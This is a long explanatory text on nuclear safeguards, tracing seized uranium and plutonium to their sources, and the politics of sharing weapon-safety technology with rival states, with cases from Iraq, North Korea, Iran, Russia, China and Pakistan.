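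Environmental swabs can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with clean cotton cloth, and laboratories analyze individual particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. A uranium particle enriched to 60 percent would contradict a declaration that a plant had never enriched uranium above 5 percent. Before sampling, inspectors swab their own hands and clothing, because they can carry particles from one site to another.

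### The limits of measurement

The IAEA's standard for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel is a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, therefore has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone could leave that much plutonium unaccounted for, even if the operator diverted none.

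The 1 percent is one standard deviation, so a reliable alarm needs an even larger discrepancy. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 132 kilograms, which would limit false alarms to one year in 20. If someone removed 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken anything. At 80 kilograms it would be 26 percent. It would reach 95 percent only at about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

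Operators can take inventory more often. Over one month the same plant would handle about 670 kilograms, with an uncertainty of about 7 kilograms, so a sudden large theft would stand out. But a full inventory usually interrupts production, and someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still collect a significant quantity in a year. Repeated measurement also does not remove a calibration error, as with the seismic estimates of Soviet tests.

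Surveillance fills this gap by monitoring the exits. Cameras and detectors don't reduce the 80-kilogram uncertainty, but a thief who could hide the loss in the accounts would still have to get the plutonium past them. If the equipment fails, inspectors have to measure the material again, which brings back the original uncertainty. A broken seal doesn't prove a theft, and only a new measurement can resolve the question.

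### Iraq and North Korea

In 1946 an American government panel warned that inspection would not be enough if national governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy (Mayhew and colleagues). Iraq bore this out before the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found it in order while Iraq built a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly at the same research complex. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel, but the war stopped it. Inspectors uncovered the enrichment program only after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers.

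The measurements of declared fuel had been correct, but the agency had done little to look for undeclared material. In 1993 it began a reform program to check that declarations were complete as well as accurate. This led in 1997 to a model for a voluntary additional agreement, under which states report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and admit inspectors to more places.

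The new approach had an early success in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a period of years, so it probably had more. The agency asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had found the discrepancy within about a year, but they could not determine how much plutonium was missing or compel the government to admit them. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first weapon three years later.

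### Iran after the bombing

Inspectors also found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites in Iran, according to Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time in 20 Years* (2026). On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material, MyJoyOnline reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy (2026)).

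The board is supposed to report such a finding to the Security Council. According to the UK government (2026), it delayed doing so to give Iran time to change course. It reported Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)).

The agency's inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the bombing in June 2025. In November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of its declared material.

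Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification* reports that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on June 13, 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This fits the agency's warning, reported by Shafaq News, that the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The whole stock weighs less than a small car, so satellites are far less useful for finding it than for counting silos.

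The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but Iran had declared one at Isfahan in 2025 that inspectors have never entered. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors reached the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other site (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA has proposed that inspectors return gradually. On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026).

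If Iran wants to hide uranium, it has reason to keep inspectors away. But it also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and the US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Coe and Vaynman described this problem, in which an inspector who confirms where the uranium is also shows an attacker where to strike. Better instruments would not help much while Iran expects to be bombed again.

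### Securing Soviet material

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the greater danger was theft by workers at its nuclear plants. Soviet security had relied on armed guards, closed cities and fear of the police more than on measured accounts of nuclear material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. He took it in small amounts that passed as normal production losses, and the police caught him by chance. The total was well short of a significant quantity, but he had exploited the same weakness as the thief at the plutonium plant above.

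From the mid-1990s, American laboratories worked with Russian institutes to protect the material, while also holding talks with them on warhead safety. The United States paid for stronger doors and vaults, radiation detectors at exits, seals that show tampering, and computerized accounts. These were ordinary measures, but a detector at the gate could have caught Smirnov whatever the account books showed. Russia ended most of the cooperation at the end of 2014, the year it annexed Crimea. Since then, outsiders have had few ways to check whether Russian plants maintain the equipment.

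The American physicist Thomas Neff, who had written a book on uranium markets, proposed getting rid of much of the material. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, he suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute the highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power plants, according to von Hippel and colleagues. Neff soon publicized the idea in *The New York Times*. Officials in the Clinton administration and Senator Pete Domenici took it up.

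Diluting weapons uranium is simple. One kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, mixed with about 30 kilograms at 1.5 percent, gives some 31 kilograms at about 4.4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel. Nobody can use that in a bomb without enriching it again. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The product supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants in that period. Russia earned roughly $17 billion, or about $850,000 per warhead.

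The plan succeeded because Russia needed money and American utilities needed fuel, so both governments had reason to continue even when relations were poor. Plutonium was harder to deal with because mixing it with uranium does not remove the danger, since a chemical plant can separate the two. The United States instead helped pay for a secure storage facility for plutonium from Soviet warheads.

Von Hippel and colleagues write that the sales and the store "may have forestalled" a black market in weapons material. Their caution is reasonable, because nobody knows how much would otherwise have been stolen. Theft was a real danger, since police seized several smaller batches in the 1990s, some of which laboratories tried to trace. However many thefts it prevented, the purchase permanently removed 500 tonnes of material that guards would otherwise still have to protect.

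### Checking past production in reactor graphite

A state could dismantle thousands of warheads under inspection and keep a hidden stock of plutonium for new ones. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know how much plutonium the state had ever produced. Written records help, but a government can falsify them. In 1994 Russia and the United States agreed to stop producing plutonium for weapons, which made each country's total easier to establish because it would no longer grow.

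Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, showed that inspectors could estimate how much plutonium a reactor had made by testing the graphite in its core. Graphite is a form of carbon that slows neutrons, and reactors with graphite cores made all Soviet plutonium and most American plutonium. The graphite contains traces of other elements, and neutrons gradually turn some of their isotopes into others. Inspectors could measure these changes to estimate the graphite's total exposure to neutrons, and from that the amount of plutonium made.

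The principle is the same as in radioactive dating. If neutrons consume one isotope and leave its neighbor nearly untouched, the ratio between them falls as

*R* = *R*₀ e^(−*σΦ*)

where *R*₀ is the ratio in unused graphite, *σ* measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and *Φ* is the total exposure. If *R* has fallen to 80 percent of its original value, *σΦ* is 0.22. At 64 percent it is twice that, and the reactor has made roughly twice as much plutonium. Inspectors would take samples from many places in the core, since exposure varies from one part to another. A government would find this hard to fake, because it would have to replace much of the graphite in a highly radioactive reactor.

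Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested the method and found it accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. If a state had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium, a 2 percent error would leave two tonnes, or 250 significant quantities, in doubt. The method would be more conclusive for a small program. North Korea's main plutonium reactor also has a graphite core, so samples from it could help settle the dispute that began in 1992, if the government allowed inspectors to take them. Highly enriched uranium would need a different method, because centrifuges contain no graphite.

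## Tracing nuclear material to its source

Guards and material accounting do not stop every theft, and police sometimes recover uranium or plutonium from smugglers. Nuclear forensics is the analysis of seized material or explosion debris to find out what it is and where it came from. Attribution identifies the people or state responsible, so it also needs police work and intelligence. American officials hope that the ability to trace a bomb will discourage states from supplying one to terrorists.

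### What a laboratory measures

Each step in making nuclear material, from the mine to the fuel plant, leaves physical and chemical traces. The table draws mainly on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007), whose scientists analyzed seized material for American police and intelligence agencies.

| What analysts measure | What it can indicate |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 compared with uranium-238 | How far a plant enriched the uranium, and so its likely use |
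| Plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239 | Whether the plutonium is weapons-grade |
| Uranium-232 and uranium-236 | That the uranium has been in a reactor |
| Isotopes of oxygen and lead | Possibly the region of production |
| Trace elements | The ore and the chemical process |
| Size, shape and texture of the grains | The manufacturing process |
| Pollen, fibers and fingerprints on the packaging | Who handled the material and its route |

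The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 indicates how long fuel stayed in a reactor, because plutonium-240 builds up over time. Operators who want plutonium for weapons take the fuel out early, while power plants leave it in for years. Analysts also examine single particles, because dissolving a whole sample would average the compositions of grains from different plants.

Most of these measurements identify a type of process. To identify a particular plant, analysts usually need samples of known origin for comparison. Livermore began building a library of such samples through contracts with American fuel suppliers, and in 2006 it signed agreements for uranium samples from Kazakhstan and Tajikistan.

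### Calculating the age of plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they purify the plutonium, and it then starts to build up again. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since purification in years is

*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*)

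Suppose a laboratory finds a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.5. Two of every three original plutonium-241 atoms then remain, and the age is 14.3 × 0.405 / 0.693, or about 8.4 years. Americium-241 also decays, but too slowly to change the result much.

The formula assumes that the chemists removed all the americium. If they left one americium atom for every 20 atoms of plutonium-241, the true age would be only about 7.4 years. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) tested the method on standard samples with documented purification dates. After roughly 50 years, the dates calculated with improved nuclear data were off by 22 days for one sample from 1970 and by about six months for another.

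Uranium is harder to date because its isotopes decay slowly. Ten years after purification, only about 28 of every million uranium-234 atoms have turned into thorium-230, so a tiny amount of thorium left over from before purification can make the material look much older than it is. Laboratories have still used thorium to date confiscated material, and the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2018) reproduces one such measurement.

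The age of nuclear material is the time since it was last purified, so it does not show when the material was stolen. It is most useful for ruling out suspected plants, since a plant that closed in 1990 cannot have purified plutonium in 2000.

### Explosion debris and the first Soviet test

Analysts can tell from the isotopes in explosion debris whether a bomb used uranium, plutonium or both. They can also estimate the grade of the material and the age of the plutonium, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). They have to allow for the explosion, which turns some isotopes into others. Some of the evidence also decays quickly. Americium-242 has a half-life of 16 hours, so only an eighth of it is left after two days.

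Chemical separation slows the tracing of nuclear material. Americium-241 and plutonium-241, for example, have almost the same mass, so a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, cannot easily distinguish them until chemists have separated the two elements. *First Measurements of Nuclear Detonation Debris with Decay Energy Spectroscopy* (2021) describes a complementary technique that its developers tried on trinitite, the glass formed from desert sand in the first nuclear test.

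Debris can also mix with plutonium already in the ground from atmospheric tests, whose fallout is everywhere. Weapons-grade plutonium has a lower proportion of plutonium-240 than this fallout. At Palomares, where two American bombs broke open in 1966, researchers used the typical composition of each source to work out how much of the plutonium in a column of sediment came from the bombs. The share was about 84 percent overall, but only 15 percent in the deepest layer (*Characterisation of the plutonium isotopic composition of a sediment core from Palomares* (2025)).

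Debris analysis had its most famous success in 1949. On September 3, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected unusually radioactive dust on a paper filter. Laboratories found that the fission products, the fragments of split atoms, had all formed at about the same time. A reactor builds up fission products over months, so this pointed to an explosion. A panel of scientists concluded that a bomb similar in composition to the first American one had exploded over the Asian landmass between August 26 and 29. The Soviet test was on August 29. The CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

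Identifying the country behind the explosion was easy because only one state in the region could have built a bomb. Analysts could not tell from the debris how the Soviet Union had obtained the design. American codebreakers exposed the spy Klaus Fuchs by reading Soviet cables. The science also did not convince everyone. In January 1953, days after leaving office, Harry Truman told a reporter that he was not convinced the Soviet Union had the bomb, although he had announced the explosion himself.

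### Seized uranium in Bulgaria and Georgia

In May 1999, Bulgarian customs officers at Rousse, on the Romanian border, searched a Turkish driver's car and found about 4 grams of highly enriched uranium in a lead container (Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*). The driver had already tried to sell the uranium in Turkey.

American laboratories examined the uranium and its packaging for months. The powder was about 73 percent uranium-235 and contained a lot of uranium-236, a sign of reprocessed reactor fuel, as *Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* explains. Dating indicated that it was last purified in about 1993. The wax and paper around the glass vial suggested Eastern Europe. The analysts had reconstructed much of the uranium's history, but they had no matching sample from a known plant and did not publicly name the plant it came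 from.

Comparing seizures can also show that several smugglers drew on one source, even if nobody can identify it. A press report relayed by OODA Loop describes highly enriched uranium seized from a former policeman, apparently in Moldova in 2011. It was the third such case in more than a decade, and all the uranium appeared to come from one restricted military site in Russia. The Rousse uranium was apparently among the three, since the driver said he had bought it in Moldova. Czech police had similar evidence in 1995, when uranium from two small seizures resembled uranium seized the year before in Prague and in Landshut, Germany.

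Georgia seized highly enriched uranium near the Armenian border in 2003 and in Tbilisi in 2006 and 2010, according to a table in *Nonproliferation Nuclear Forensics*. Each seizure was well under 1 percent of the amount needed for a bomb. Russian analysts reportedly confirmed that the 2006 material was highly enriched but said they could not determine where it came from. Outsiders could not check this claim without samples from Russian plants. Police caught the smugglers, but the public record does not establish who took the uranium or from which building.

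### Whether tracing can deter a supplier

In 2018, the US strategy against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction held that deterring a state from helping terrorists required the means "to quickly and accurately attribute such support," according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. The argument depends on four premises:

- Investigators can identify where the material came from.
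- They can do it in time to affect the response.
- Their evidence is strong enough for leaders to act on.
- A state that might supply the material expects all of this, and expects punishment.

Missing reference samples make it less certain that investigators can identify a material's source. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) concluded that a complete worldwide collection of samples was impossible but also unnecessary, because a better understanding of production methods would let analysts predict what a material should look like. This should work for telling one type of plant from another, but it is less promising for telling apart two plants that use the same process.

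Governments keep much of the data used to trace nuclear material secret because it could reveal details of their weapons programs. One compromise is for each country to maintain its own library of this data and answer questions about a seized sample. An innocent country could then show that the material was not its own, but a guilty one could falsely report no match. Secrecy also causes problems within a single government. American officials repeatedly told the academies' committee that barriers between classified databases would be removed in an emergency. The committee called this a mistake because nobody had shown that the procedures would work.

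The speed of tracing depends on people as well as instruments. After an explosion, a US Army unit would collect debris from the ground, guided by models of where the wind had carried it. These models are least reliable in the first hours, and a poor sample hampers every later step. The committee wanted every collection team to include a Department of Energy scientist, which had been optional.

Deterrence depends less on tracing the material quickly than officials often suggest. A government that expects to be punished after two months has almost as much reason for restraint as one that expects it after two days. Fast results matter more for preventing a second attack, and for stopping an angry president from retaliating against the wrong country before laboratories have identified the source.

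It is hard to predict how much proof leaders would want. Truman doubted strong evidence, but other leaders might act on weak evidence. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that lingering uncertainty would stop Israel from retaliating against Iran if Hezbollah set off a nuclear bomb in Israel (The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*), and they are probably right. But if leaders would punish the usual suspect whatever the evidence, a different supplier might expect that suspect to take the blame. Forensics could then be most valuable for clearing an innocent state.

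The academies' committee also found that laboratories calculated and expressed uncertainty differently. A president with no scientific training could easily mistake a 70 percent match for proof.

Theft is the biggest problem for the argument. Michael Levi, in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguished between a state that deliberately hands over a weapon and one that loses it through poor security. A threat of retaliation cannot deter a government from a transfer it never decided to make, though it might persuade that government to guard its stocks better. The threat could also backfire, because a government that discovered a theft would have a reason to hide it when a warning would help most. It would also hardly be credible against Russia, which could itself retaliate.

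No public evidence shows that a government meant to supply the smugglers in any of the seizures above. The smuggling looks like the work of insiders and petty dealers. Tracing can still help by showing which site is losing material, so that its owner can fix the security.

### Lieber and Press on attribution without forensics

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argued that a state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon would be caught with or without laboratory analysis of the material. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 73 percent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks, and of 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally.

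They then argued that once the terrorist group was identified, its state sponsor would be easy to find. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A leader would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group he knew well, and that relationship would be easier to trace. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough fissile material to make one. They concluded that giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal for a state as launching it openly.

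In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of their article in International Security, Lieber and Press credited the high success rate to intercepted phone calls, informants, allies' tips and ordinary detective work. They supported fixing the gaps in nuclear forensics but warned that officials who lamented those gaps in public could encourage an enemy to think an anonymous attack was possible.

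The 97 percent figure refers to identifying the attackers, but deterring a supplier depends on identifying the state behind them. No case in the data involved a nuclear weapon, and a government that gave one away would try much harder to hide its role than a sponsor of ordinary bombings would. Lieber and Press could fairly answer that investigators would also search much harder.

The number of suspects has also grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017. Iran, also on that list, later built up its stock of highly enriched uranium.

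Forensics is more useful when intelligence leaves a longer list of possible suppliers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the suppliers on the list are equally likely, and a laboratory test matches the true source 95 percent of the time and each other source 5 percent of the time.

| Equally likely suppliers | Chance of naming the right one without the test | Chance that a supplier is guilty if the test matches it |
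|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 95 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 68 percent |

Intelligence and laboratory work each make the other more useful. Lieber and Press are right that detective work usually narrows the list of possible suppliers most, but it may leave two or three, and leaders should not retaliate when their odds of choosing the right one are no better than even. The figures are also valid only if the true supplier is on the list, and it may not be after a theft.

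The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) is a reply to Lieber and Press's article. Lieber and Press made a strong case that states are unlikely to deliberately give nuclear weapons to terrorists. Their evidence is much less relevant to stolen material, which is what police have found.

### The capability in 2025 and 2026

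The academies' committee found in 2021 that American forensics had improved since 2010, but warned that it would decline without steady support, as funding had stopped growing after 2016. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* proposes cutting forensics research from $37.8 million to $30 million, or 21 percent. But the government also requests $152 million more for a broader program that covers emergency response and forensic operations. Part of this increase would pay for turning laboratory methods into field equipment and for adding new reactor fuels to the national archive of nuclear materials.

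American and British scientists met in September 2025 to make their forensic methods more compatible, so that the two governments could issue joint statements about who was responsible for an attack (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025). Agreement between two close allies may not persuade other countries. The National Interest argues that forensics can influence foreign governments' behavior only if they also accept the science.

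The largest international exercise so far ended in May 2026. PNNL, an American laboratory that helped run it, reports that 27 laboratories from 26 countries and the European Commission analyzed four uranium samples from two fictional crime scenes (PNNL, 2026). Each laboratory reported after 24 hours, one week and two months, and some also examined fingerprints, shell casings and chinchilla hair. The exercise tested smuggling cases, so it gives little indication of how laboratories would handle debris from a real explosion.

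Britain maintains a national forensic library and tests it in exercises, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (2025). Other countries are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 IAEA experts visited Romania to help connect its emergency services, forensic scientists and prosecutors, so that courts could use the results (Prompt Media's *AIEA sprijină România în consolidarea capacității de investigare a incidentelor nucleare* (2026)).

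## Sharing safety technology with rival states

A government with better locks, safer warheads or better ways to guard plutonium has to decide whether to share them with its rivals. The United States has faced this decision with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and has treated them differently.

### Reasons to help and reasons to refuse

A state can gain from a rival's safety devices even if it wants the rival to be weaker in every other way. A Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders. An accidental explosion at a rival's base could look like the start of an attack, and a thief could sell a stolen warhead to anyone.

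Sharing safety technology can also look like approval of proliferation. If a new nuclear state receives technical help soon after its first test, other governments may expect the same treatment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help what it classes as non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons, and officials can interpret this ban as covering weapon locks.

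Sharing safety technology may expose the helping state's own designs, since an engineer who learns how an American weapon lock resists tampering also learns what a thief would have to defeat. Politicians who approve the help can also suffer serious political damage at home, because voters notice a leaked secret but not an accident that was prevented.

The recipient may also refuse the technology. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected any American device in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch."

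### Ding's four cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He chose four cases in which, by his reading, American decision-makers thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks. The United States shared its technology in only some of them, which suggests that this judgment was not enough.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | Outcome |
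|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic ideas | Shared |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex techniques | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex techniques | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex techniques | Withheld |

Ding's explanation is that complex safety systems depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. By contrast, a coded lock is basically a switch in the arming circuit that closes only for the right code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, and Soviet engineers could have worked out their own version from an outline like his.

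A modern lock is much harder to share because engineers have to build it into a particular warhead so that nobody can reach the circuits behind it. A foreign adviser would need to know where those circuits are, which the host keeps secret. The host would want to know which designs the adviser had tried and why they failed. Engineers have such conversations only if they trust each other not to pry, and Ding argues that this trust takes years of contact to build.

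The Soviet case is the best evidence against a simple political explanation. The United States shared the idea with the Soviets around the time of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were far more hostile than they were with China in the 1990s. But there are only four cases, and Russia differed from China and Pakistan in more ways than the trust between engineers.

### The warhead exchange with Russia

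In November 1991, Viktor Mikhailov, the official who had heard Neff's uranium proposal a month earlier, came to Washington and asked for help with the safety and security of Russia's nuclear weapons, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford University's research center CISAC. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Russia had to bring thousands of warheads back from the other republics and dismantle many of them.

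In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), American and Russian participants describe how their cooperation began. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos privately told their hosts that some cooperation might help with problems in dismantling warheads. While the US government considered its reply, Sandia began its own program, and one of its vice presidents set aside $1 million from the weapons budget. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian specialists.

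Some of the trust dated back to the joint nuclear tests of 1988. Evgeny Avrorin, a Russian weapons scientist, said those tests determined everything that came later. Before the tests, the Soviet side worried that the cables for measuring yield would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed secrets about the bomb. The engineers agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need.

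The U.S. and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994. The text, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), allowed them to exchange only unclassified information. It covered safety during dismantlement, protection of warheads "through external means," and advice on what each country could safely publish about warhead design. A broader scientific program that began in 1996 also kept to unclassified topics, avoided direct applications to warheads, and was meant to benefit both countries, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023).

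These rules qualify Ding's description of the techniques as complex. Russia received accident-resistant containers, railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams, but the public record does not show that it received an American lock or strong link. The two sides did work closely on monitoring. Russian engineers built a system that tracked the condition of a warhead inside its container, Sandia built a similar one, and each side then tested the other's. Engineers learn things from such tests that they could not learn from a manual, so this project fits Ding's theory well.

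One successful exchange involved little tacit knowledge. High explosive sometimes stuck to other warhead parts during dismantlement, and in 2000 Livermore scientists told a workshop in the Russian city of Sarov how they dissolved it with a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russian specialists announced that the United States "has given us a gift." A single presentation was enough to convey the method. Trust mattered earlier, because the Russians had to be willing to admit that they had a problem.

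Russian officials believed that the United States had promised them high-speed computers, but American export rules prohibited the sale, and the disappointment strained relations for years. Such computers can help scientists design warheads as well as check their safety.

Ding dates the exchange to 2007, but the participants say the agreement expired in 2005 and the last projects ended by 2009. Several Americans thought the program lost its focus after 2000, when it took on arms control and more laboratories joined. The American side also proposed new documents on liability and intellectual property, and discussing them took a long time. In 2003, Russian officials told one institute not to sign any new contracts. The laboratories developed ways to verify that a warhead had been dismantled, but neither government has used them.

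### China's requests

The American laboratories had a longer relationship with Chinese scientists, but they shared much less about weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the relationship in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

In 1982 Harold Agnew became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks whose value he had recognized after a trip to Europe in 1960. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

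The legal argument against helping China was weak, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964. The treaty was a stronger objection to helping Pakistan, which first tested in 1998.

By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through strict handling. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. They suspected that Russia had already helped China with locks. After visiting the Chinese weapons laboratory that October, Hecker recommended cooperation in four fields, including scientific research and weapon safety. He considered scientific research the best place to build trust, while his hosts had shown particular interest in making the weapons themselves safer.

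The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Six agencies supervised it, and most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. American scientists lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons designers, but they still hoped that work on permitted subjects would lead back to weapon safety. In June 1998, the two countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

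Then a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated Chinese spying. Its report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The press focused on Los Alamos, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. It never charged him with espionage, but he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. According to Hecker, the affair ended the cooperation.

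### Trust or politics

Hecker's account supports part of Ding's explanation. Like Ding, he thought scientists had to work together on less sensitive subjects before they could discuss weapon safety. Long visits also transferred skills. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed extended stays at American laboratories, learning to measure and account for nuclear material, and they helped found China's safeguards system.

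But the same visits show that Chinese and American engineers could share know-how when their governments allowed it. Officials refused the request for locks in 1982 without trying technical cooperation, and in 1994 they removed weapon safety from the program against the advice of the scientists who knew their Chinese counterparts best. In Russia, by contrast, political leaders endorsed the work. Rady Ilkaev, who led much of the early cooperation on the Russian side, said their approval had spared the engineers most of the bureaucratic obstacles.

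The espionage fears also cast doubt on Ding's choice of cases. If most officials in Washington thought cooperation with China was dangerous, it is hard to say that American decision-makers believed its benefits outweighed its risks. Whether they did depends on which officials count as the decision-makers. Charles Curtis, the Energy Department's under secretary, supported Hecker, but the State Department prevailed.

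The officials had some reason for caution. China was preparing its final nuclear tests and told Hecker that it needed a few more for safety. A July 1996 test did demonstrate insensitive high explosive, but a test during Hecker's 1994 visit helped China develop smaller warheads that could later go on multiple-warhead missiles. The contact was not purely scientific on the American side either, since three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis.

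In the Chinese case, politics explains at least the decision to withhold help better than a lack of trust between engineers does. Ding's theory better explains why the cooperation was hard to restart, since political decisions determine whether engineers will know each other ten years later. His theory also explains why officials could share the basic idea with Moscow in the early 1960s, when engineers on the two sides had no such relationship.

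Pakistan's case is harder to judge. The New York Times reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million after September 2001 on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. The administration debated sharing permissive action links and decided against it. Legal limits, secrecy and Pakistani suspicion were all reasons not to share them, so we can't tell from this case whether Ding's explanation or the political ones account for the decision.

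### Whether better locks encourage riskier deployment

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the command of nuclear weapons, has applied the idea to weapon locks. A new nuclear state without locks may store its weapons in pieces, far from the troops who would use them. If another country supplies good locks, the state's leaders may feel safe enough to keep the weapons assembled and spread them among military units.

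An example with invented numbers shows when this would matter.

| How the state keeps its weapons | Chance of unauthorized use, per weapon per year |
|---|---|
| In pieces | 1 in a million |
| Assembled, with locks | 10 in a million |
| Assembled, without locks | 100 in a million |

If the state would have assembled its weapons anyway, the locks reduce the risk by 90 in a million. If the state assembles them only because it has the locks, the risk rises by 9 in a million. With these figures, sharing the locks reduces the expected risk as long as the chance that they cause assembly is less than ten times the chance that the state would assemble its weapons anyway. If there is a 5 percent chance that it would do so anyway, for example, sharing reduces the expected risk as long as the chance that the locks cause assembly is below 50 percent.

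There is little historical evidence for Feaver's concern. Kennedy's decision to resume weapons transfers to allied forces just before he approved the locks fits the concern but does not prove it. The evidence from China is weaker. China gained safer explosives in the 1990s, and the research institute SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. But these changes came almost three decades apart, and China also had a strategic reason for the second, since warheads already on missiles are ready sooner.

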